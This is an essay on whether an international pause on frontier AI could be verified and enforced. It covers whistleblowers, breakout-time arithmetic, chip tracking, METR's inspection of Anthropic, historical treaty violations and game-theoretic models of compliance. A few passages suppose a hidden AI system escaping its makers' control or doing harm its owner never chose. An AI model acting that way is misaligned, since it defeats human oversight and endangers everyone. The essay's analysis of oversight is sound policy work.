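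*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert projects. One model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The paper also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. Such an offer might have appealed to someone like Vladimir Pasechnik, whose defection exposed much of the Soviet biological weapons programme, but only after it had been growing for most of two decades.

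Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier AI research, which is a fairly small number to watch. Intelligence agencies could notice if a few hundred of them stopped publishing and moved to the same town. But AI systems are taking over more of the research, and a project that needs fewer people has fewer potential informants. Scher adds that AI systems are harder to find than human researchers, although monitoring them closely raises fewer legal objections.

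### How long a violator needs

Breakout time runs from the start of a breach until the violator has the banned capability. For a project that already has its chips, building and staff, most of that time may be the training run itself:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved).

Assuming, as before, that an H100 has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and training runs at 40 per cent of that, 10,000 H100s do 4 × 10^18 operations a second. They would take about 290 days to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. Sixteen H100s, the most the draft treaty would let anyone keep without inspection, would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At full speed, the first run would take about four months and the second about two years, but training rarely gets close to full speed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

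These figures cover one successful run. A real project would also need compute for experiments and failed attempts, which would lengthen the breakout time, while having more chips would shorten it. Plan A, for example, allows for 1.5 per cent of existing AI chips staying hidden, or about 300,000 of today's 20.2 million. A single government that held all of them could complete 10^26 FLOP in about ten days if the chips matched the H100 and it could run them together.

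### Better algorithms make the project smaller

As algorithms improve, a violator needs fewer chips for the same result. In 2025, Scher and colleagues cited a rate of improvement that cuts the compute needed to a third each year. AI progress has sped up since, at least at some companies, so the table also shows a rate twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, which cuts the compute needed to a ninth each year. Both columns give the number of H100s needed to do in 290 days what 10,000 can do in that time today.

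| Years from now | Requirement falls to a third each year | Requirement falls to a ninth each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3,300 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 120 |
| 3 | 370 | 14 |

In either case, the project becomes too small for satellites to detect reliably within a year. At the faster rate, it would fit within the treaty's 16-chip allowance after three years. A pause that also banned research should slow this, and Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would cut the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. Scher calls that guess speculative, and it depends on governments enforcing the ban.

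### Adding up the chances of detection

Suppose governments have a 30 per cent chance each year of finding a particular hidden project. If the years are independent, the chance that they miss it three years running is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent, so they have about a 66 per cent chance of finding it within three years.

The project with 10,000 chips has a breakout time of 290 days, and the chance of detecting it in that time is only about 25 per cent. Governments also need time to confirm what they have found and agree on a response. If that takes four months, they have to find the project in its first 170 days, and the chance drops to about 15 per cent. The secret production of CFC-11 went on for about five years before anyone announced it, long enough for a hidden training run to finish several times over.

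The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Suppose 30 per cent of hidden projects have an employee who will talk within a year, and the rest have loyal staff and leave no other trace. Governments would find 30 per cent in the first year and none after that, so their chance of having found any given project would still be 30 per cent after three years or ten.

Different detection methods can fail together for similar reasons. Three methods that each have a 30 per cent chance of finding a project in a given year would have a combined chance of 66 per cent if their failures were unrelated. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a smaller facility is harder to tell apart from an ordinary building and also employs fewer people who might talk. A project small enough to be missed by satellites is therefore also less likely to be exposed by an informant.

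The connection between detection methods sometimes helps the enforcer. An intelligence agency can use a strange electricity bill to decide which building to watch, and one defector can name a dozen sites. Nobody knows the yearly chance of finding a hidden AI project, so the 30 per cent is only an illustration.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

Outside inspection of AI companies has begun on a small scale. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, examined Amodei's company, Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This is the nearest thing so far to a trial of the embedded evaluators that Amodei wants.

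Outside evaluations of AI models are usually much more limited. Before Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on benchmark scores and answers that Anthropic supplied. METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it.

METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR saw internal data on training compute, staffing and unreleased models. It took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's AI models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor got the chance.

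Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear specifications. They would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

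METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not apply to messier work.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible reason if one fears a race, but a company would also want to withhold such information for commercial reasons. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

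METR also compared Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was accurate if one takes 1.97 literally, but few readers would have guessed that the figure was so close to two.

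METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected of future models. In May, METR (2026) had found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak survey of staff.

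Someone watching only product launches would probably have missed the acceleration in AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by progress at the old pace, and that the faster trend is clear only when unreleased models are included. This is a good argument for putting evaluators inside companies.

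The assessment also shows how hard a pacing rule would be to enforce. If the law had allowed Anthropic to speed up by at most half, METR could not have said with confidence whether the company was breaking it, even after eleven weeks at a cooperative company. Permanent evaluators might narrow the range. METR's team left at the end of October, whereas Scher notes that the American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. But even permanent evaluators would see only what happened at the company they were watching, and they could easily miss a secret data centre in another country.

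### Can a large project stay hidden?

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working alongside a company's staff could make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. The article compares hiding one to getting a plane off a runway without air traffic control noticing. Scher and colleagues argue that hiding a project would also be hard under their treaty, because frontier development needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. At the price they give, 10,000 H100s would cost about $310 million, and would need a building with the power supply of a small town.

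The argument is convincing for runs of that size in known data centres. Sceptics worry about chips that no inspector knows of, including the several hundred thousand that smugglers have probably taken into China. Running 300,000 H100s in one place would take around 300 megawatts, and satellites should easily find a site that uses that much power. But Scher and Thiergart warn that a ban would push violators towards dispersed training, in which one model is trained across several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. However, every extra site needs technicians, suppliers and a power connection, which gives more people a chance to notice the project.

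Research is even harder to find. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that developers had worked out about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important improvements show their full benefit only in large training runs. A small secret laboratory could therefore invent a better training method but would have trouble proving that it worked.

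Scher, who helped write the treaty, also wrote the paper describing small research clusters as effectively undetectable. The two positions are compatible because the case for the treaty depends on dangerous projects staying large. They are large today, but how long they stay that way depends on how well a ban on research would work, and nobody has tried one.

Starting early would help. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that once governments track every new chip, they have to search only for chips made before tracking began, and each year of delay means more of those. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may not stay so concentrated for long, and that the period when this concentration is useful may be about as long as the meters would take to develop.

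If inspectors and chip records were in place today, a government that began a secret frontier-scale training run would probably be caught eventually, though quite possibly after the run had finished. In three years, an equally capable model might need only a few hundred chips. By then, inspectors would depend mostly on someone inside the project to report it.

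## What the cases have in common and whether an AI pause could survive cheating

The table compares the main violations of the six bans. The years until exposure run from the start of the violation, or from the start of the ban if the activity predated it.

| Ban | Form of noncompliance | Who knew | Years until exposure | Response | Fate of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Covert Soviet programme | American intelligence suspected it by 1980; Britain and the United States had an insider's account from 1989 | 9 to a formal public accusation, 17 to a Russian admission | Accusations, private protests, then visits that lapsed | In force, still without inspectors |
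| Chemical weapons | Late destruction in the open; hidden stocks in Syria | All members knew of the delay; inspectors doubted Syria from 2014 | None for the delay; 12 to the discovery of Syria's munitions | Members tolerated the delay; Syria lost its vote, and three states struck it from the air | In force, with all the large declared stocks destroyed |
| Nuclear weapons | Secret programmes inside and outside the treaty | The United States, often years before others | About 3 for Israel, roughly 10 for Iraq | The United States concealed five cases and publicised eight | In force, with nine nuclear states |
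| Moratoria in biology | Exempt and private virus research; a covert experiment on embryos | Funders; a few foreign scientists | Under 2 for the embryos | Exemptions for virus research; prison for He Jiankui | Stricter rules, and no further known births |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Covert production of CFC-11 | Foam makers, perhaps local officials | About 5 | China inspected and prosecuted | In force, and emissions fell back |
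| AI chip exports | Smuggling, besides legal sales and rentals | Dealers and buyers; American officials in part | Under 3 to the first large prosecutions | Prosecutions, while Washington loosened and then tightened the rules | In force, but leaking |

None of these bans collapsed because of its violators. But some of the violations ended soon after exposure, while others went on for decades.

### Which violations ended

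The most important factor was whether a government backed the violator. China could close foam factories and jail He Jiankui because it had no interest in protecting them. The Soviet and Syrian governments were themselves the violators, and admissions came only after they had fallen. Roberts noted in 2001 that there were few historical examples of a state returning to compliance without a change of regime.

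In the exceptions, the violator wanted something that the enforcer could withhold. South Korea needed American loans and protection, the Soviet Union wanted the next arms treaty more than its radar, and Russia wanted foreign money to close its CFC plants. However, leverage was useless if the enforcer preferred to use it for something else. Nixon would not hold back the jets that Israel wanted, and Reagan needed Pakistan for the war in Afghanistan. Knowing what else an enforcer wants from the violator helps predict how firmly it will act.

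When production is visible, an enforcer can find a violation and later confirm that it has ended. Air samples showed emissions of CFC-11 falling, and satellite images could show the radar being dismantled, but no outsider could check a germ laboratory that way.

Substitutes also made it easier to stop. Foam makers could switch to another gas, and most couples at risk of passing on a disease can have their embryos screened. Even South Korea had a partial substitute for a nuclear bomb, since American troops were already there to deter an attack.

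Military value is a less reliable guide. Nuclear weapons are valuable, and most of the countries whose programmes the United States concealed kept theirs. But germ weapons added little to the Soviet nuclear arsenal, and the germ weapons programme still outlasted the Soviet Union, partly because the institutes that ran it depended on its funding.

By these standards, a company that broke an AI pause on its own would resemble a foam maker, and its government could probably stop it. A secret state laboratory would resemble Biopreparat. It would have a powerful protector, possibly great military value, and no exact substitute. Its data centre might be visible at first, but less so as better algorithms reduced the number of chips it needed. Six cases can't show how much each factor matters, because the factors tend to occur together.

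### How much cheating a treaty can take

Scholars disagree about whether treaties need punishment. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that states mostly intend to keep their agreements, and usually fail because the text is ambiguous, they lack money or skill, or the changes take longer than planned. Chayes and Chayes therefore recommend talks, assistance and openness, with coercion kept for flagrant cases.

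On this view a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance, which its members settle through politics. Chayes and Chayes compare such a treaty to a speed limit, which still restrains traffic even though American police usually ignore drivers going about ten miles an hour over it. Similarly, the United States protested against the Soviet radar for years but never seriously considered leaving the treaty.

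They also think that once enough members defect, or a major one commits a flagrant breach, the rest may give up. In 1989 Japan considered using its legal right to opt out of a new ban on the ivory trade. The United States and several European governments pressed Japan until it joined, because the ban would have done little without such a large buyer. Opting out would have been legal, so the pressure reflected the danger to the ban and not the seriousness of any offence.

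Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, reply that high compliance proves little, because governments choose which treaties to sign and may choose ones that require little change. They call a treaty *deep* if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it, and argue that deep treaties need strong enforcement.

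In one example, two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to cut them. If one cheats, the other abandons the deal for a set number of periods. Two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a cut of 5 per cent. As the cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so the retaliation has to last longer. Even permanent retaliation can't protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the assumed payoffs, but the general point is that the threat to end a deal can support only a limited amount of cooperation.

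The two camps explain the same success differently. From 1954, international rules limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, and compliance was poor. In 1978 governments began to require separate ballast tanks, which keep oil out of the discharged water, and nearly every owner complied. Chayes and Chayes stress that inspectors could easily check the tanks. Downs and colleagues stress that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Both features probably mattered. An AI agreement might likewise benefit from rules about hardware, such as how many chips a building may hold and how they connect, because inspectors can check hardware more easily than what the chips are computing.

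A pause in frontier AI would be very deep, since each party would have to stop something it badly wants to do. Chayes and Chayes would probably call for strict compliance here too. They expect the acceptable level of compliance to depend on how much each party relies on the others, and a country that halted its own AI projects would be relying completely on its rival. The two theories therefore disagree less about an AI pause than about treaties in general.

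The ozone treaty may be a poor precedent for such a deep agreement. Downs and colleagues cite economists who found that its early cuts were mostly ones polluters were already willing to make. But that paper came out in 1996, before developing countries had phased out CFCs. The later phase-out was deeper, and rich countries secured it largely by paying for it.

### What could follow detection

A response that only restores the earlier balance is a weak deterrent, so Iklé wanted the injured country to show that it was ready to make a "double sacrifice" by spending more on defence and accepting the risk of a faster arms race.

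If one side cheats on an AI pause, the obvious response is for the other to resume development too. That may not restore the balance, because the cheater has a head start. It would also restart the race that the pause was meant to prevent, so a government that feared the race might hesitate to respond this way, and a cheater could count on that. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders under their treaty might have to weigh the risk from a suspected covert project against the risk of cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

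A better penalty would hurt the violator without restarting the race, for example by cutting off its supply of chips or disabling its data centres. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) suggests that parties could put approved data centres where the other side could attack them if the agreement broke down. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing for himself.) This vulnerability might make both sides trust the deal more, but an attack could start a war. The arrangement would also do nothing about a site that nobody had found.

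*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a useful test for an agreement's design, which is how little it would increase the first defector's chance of winning the race. A pause that leaves every country with large stocks of idle chips does badly on this test, since a defector could start using them at once.

Finke expects more violations if a treaty gives its members too little freedom to leave. If a member leaves lawfully and gives notice, the others at least know what is happening, but if it secretly breaches the treaty, they keep pausing while it advances. However, an easy exit makes the pause less dependable from the start.

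Experience since 2001 has been a little more encouraging than Roberts expected. He feared that if both Iraq and North Korea kept their illegal weapons programmes, other states might lose faith in arms control and arm themselves. North Korea did build nuclear weapons, but South Korea and Japan have not, in large part because the United States protects them. No ally could offer similar protection if a hidden AI system escaped its makers' control.

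### When one violator is enough

How much cheating a ban can survive depends on how the harm from each violation adds up. Suppose ten countries each produce a tenth of the supply of a harmful gas, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of cheating on a ban. On average, the ban still prevents 95 per cent of the harm.

Now suppose that any one of the ten could cause the entire catastrophe by cheating. The ban then works only if all ten comply, and the chance of that is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, each country's chance of cheating would have to fall to about half a per cent.

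Scher and colleagues think artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a danger of the second sort, since "any actor building ASI, anywhere on earth, would threaten everyone." Other dangers from AI look more like the gas. If the main worry is lost jobs, or criminals using widely available models, the harm probably grows with the amount of development and use, so a pause that stopped most of that activity would prevent most of the harm. People may disagree about how strict a pause must be because they want it to prevent different dangers.

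The 60 per cent figure also assumes that the countries decide independently. In practice, one country's breach might prompt another's, making several violations at once more likely. Full compliance would be more likely with fewer parties, since two countries with the same odds would both comply about 90 per cent of the time. But countries outside the treaty can still build AI, so they would still pose a risk.

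A country that cheats may also fail. If each cheater had a one in five chance of building a dangerous system before somebody stopped it, the chance of a successful violation would be 1 per cent per country, and the chance that none of the ten succeeded would be about 90 per cent. Inspectors and enforcers can therefore make a pause much safer without catching everyone.

### How much time a leaky pause could buy

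A covert project would probably have far fewer chips than today's leading companies. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a violator with a tenth of the leader's compute would need a little over two years to reach the point where the leader had stopped, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. A pause could therefore delay more advanced AI by several years even if someone violated it from the first day.

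Reaching that point would not be a catastrophe if the parties had stopped at a safe level, because the violator would only have caught up with models that others already had and would still need to go further. Carlsmith also expects research to slow during a pause, because fewer people would work on it, with less compute for experiments. But AI systems that do research could speed it up. If the compute requirement halved every four months, the two delays would shrink to about one and two years.

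Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer, if it tightened its compute limits as algorithms improved. He doubts that a pause could last for decades. He also thinks the first few years would be the most valuable for alignment research, so a pause with some cheating might do much of its good before the cheating became dangerous.

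*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models why a pause would get harder to keep. In its main example, a country six months behind races while the leader has halted. Catching up takes it 12 months instead of six, because about four-fifths of its initial progress came from learning from the leader, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. The leader therefore has roughly 12 months to notice and respond.

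In the model, both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so compute doubles every six months even though neither is supposed to train a better AI model. By month 24, a secret advance would take less than six months to close the same gap. With less time to respond, each side has to spend more on monitoring to deter the other. After about 19 months in the example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

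| Change to the example | How long cooperation remains worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both sides also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

Plan A has a pause of five years, longer than any of these. Gan's numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows what either government would give up to avoid a catastrophe. The direction of the effect is more believable than the dates. The effect also depends on letting chip stocks grow, and a pause that limited new chip production would slow the effect.

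Scher and colleagues considered going further and dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them. A violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this because people would have lost the use of AI that is already safe. A pause that lets people keep more of today's AI therefore leaves its enforcers less time to deal with a violator.

### Selective enforcement under an AI pause

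Washington and Beijing would probably both punish a company that cheated for profit. China did so with CFC makers, and American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of a large American server company with diverting chips to China. But neither government could be trusted to expose a company that cheated on its behalf.

The American response to cheating by an ally is harder to predict. The United States stopped South Korea's nuclear programme but tolerated Israel's. An ally's forbidden AI model might strengthen the American side against China, which would give the United States a reason to allow it that it never had with South Korea's programme. China would have the same reason to tolerate cheating by a friendly country.

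Either government might also keep quiet about the other's violation. In Carnegie and Carson's model, governments do this for fear that other countries will imitate the violator. That fear would matter less than with nuclear weapons, because few countries could respond to the news by building frontier AI. The main reason for silence would be domestic politics. If an American president announced that China was cheating, American companies and Congress would demand to resume development, so a president who still wanted the pause might prefer to complain in private.

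Private pressure worked on South Korea, and staying silent about a violation may sometimes preserve a useful agreement. Silence becomes dangerous if the government that stays silent also starts its own secret project. Both countries would then be racing while appearing to comply, and everyone else would believe the pause was holding. Roberts warned in 2001 that nobody would feel an urgent need to repair an arms control system that had weakened "substantively but not visibly".

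One partial remedy is to give several governments, or an inspectorate that doesn't answer to Washington or Beijing, access to the same evidence. This would make concealment harder but also create more places where company or intelligence agency secrets could leak.

Exemptions for powerful states make a ban easier to negotiate. The five recognised nuclear powers were very unlikely to sign a treaty that took away their weapons. An exemption is easier for other members to accept if it has a limit, like the one-tonne allowance for chemical agents, or an end date, like the ozone treaty's grace period for developing countries. The nuclear exemption has neither, and other members still resent it.

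An unlimited military exemption would harm an AI pause more than it would most bans. If a single project can cause a catastrophe, a permitted project is as dangerous as a hidden one. An exempt laboratory would also give every rival a reason to start its own. A small, inspected allowance for defensive research might be tolerable, but someone would have to define "defensive" and keep lowering the allowance's compute limit as algorithms improved.

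### What the historical record leaves out

The table contains only violations that somebody found. Downs and colleagues cite a historian's finding that the United States missed most of Japan's breaches of the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships in the 1920s and 1930s. One Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent heavier than announced. An observer relying on American intelligence at the time would have thought the treaty was working better than it was.

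If some violations are hidden, bans stop less than they seem to, but they can also survive more cheating than anyone has noticed. Chayes and Chayes doubt that anyone could calculate an overall rate of compliance anyway. They ask how one would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

The six cases also aren't a random sample. They are well-known bans with well-documented violators, and all of them lasted long enough to leave a record. The sample leaves out treaties that governments never agreed on, perhaps because they expected cheating, and agreements that cheating helped to destroy, such as the treaty on intermediate-range missiles that ended in 2019. The survival of all six bans is therefore only weak evidence about whether another ban would survive.

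AI also differs from weapons because a superintelligent system might do harm that its owner never chose. A hidden stock of nerve gas harms nobody until someone decides to use it, and fear of retaliation can prevent that decision. Threatening the owner of a superintelligent system would not prevent harm the owner did not choose. But the owner would be in danger too, and a government that believed this would have a reason to comply even if it expected never to be caught, a reason the makers of CFC-11 did not have.

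Cheating on an AI pause also takes fewer resources as algorithms improve, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb has a physical minimum. And AI has far more civilian uses than nerve gas, so a ban would hurt many more people, who would want exemptions.

### Whether governments would want to comply

Some sceptics think the discussion of cheating is premature. James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, argues that governments agreed on nuclear arms control because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them all. He sees no such shared fear of AI, and thinks China expects to manage the risks without a pause. China might even negotiate in order to slow the United States. He writes that in earlier talks on conventional arms, China proposed limits that covered American weapons but not its own.

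Lewis adds that "AI is not a weapon" and that governments should amend existing weapons treaties instead. That is a reasonable answer to the problem he starts from, the use of AI to design germ weapons, but much less so to the fear that an AI system could itself be dangerous. His point about shared fear is harder to dismiss. The hotline that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026 suggests some shared concern, but a hotline requires very little of either government.

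*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) is even more pessimistic. If its assumptions hold, the only stable outcome is for everyone to accelerate, even though all would be better off if everyone held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating, regardless of what the other does. The paper concedes that in formal models of an AI race, the result depends on the numbers used.

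Carlsmith argues that the situation may be closer to a *stag hunt*, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if a country rushes ahead alone, 60 per cent if its rival wins the race, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If the country values a safe victory at 100, rushing while the other side waits is worth 50 on average. Waiting too is worth 90 per cent of the value it puts on a shared outcome, so it should wait if that value is more than about 56.

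The result changes if the country thinks AI is fairly safe. If it puts the risk at 5 per cent from rushing and 1 per cent from waiting, it should wait only if the shared outcome is worth at least 96 per cent as much as victory. A treaty that is nearly self-enforcing between two governments that fear AI could therefore be hopeless between two that are confident it is safe. In Gan's model, racing remains a stable outcome if each side expects the other to race, even when an agreement would benefit both.

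Carlsmith supports serious work on restraint, but he has doubts that go beyond cheating. Enforcing a pause could concentrate power in one government or one international project, and democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states. He also sees a problem in deciding when development may safely resume. Inspectors would need to study a company's most valuable methods, and some inspectors might pass those methods to a rival government, whose hidden project would then advance faster. More thorough safety checks might therefore give cheaters more help.

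He also estimates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Delaying safe superintelligence also does harm, because people go on dying of causes it might have prevented and humanity stays exposed to other disasters. His estimate assumes that nobody cheats. If some developers do, the risk their hidden projects add has to be subtracted from the reduction. If safety research removed 3 percentage points of risk in a year and covert projects added 1, the pause would still be well worth continuing. If safety research later removed only 1 point a year while covert projects added 2, it would be time to end the pause or enforce it much more strictly.
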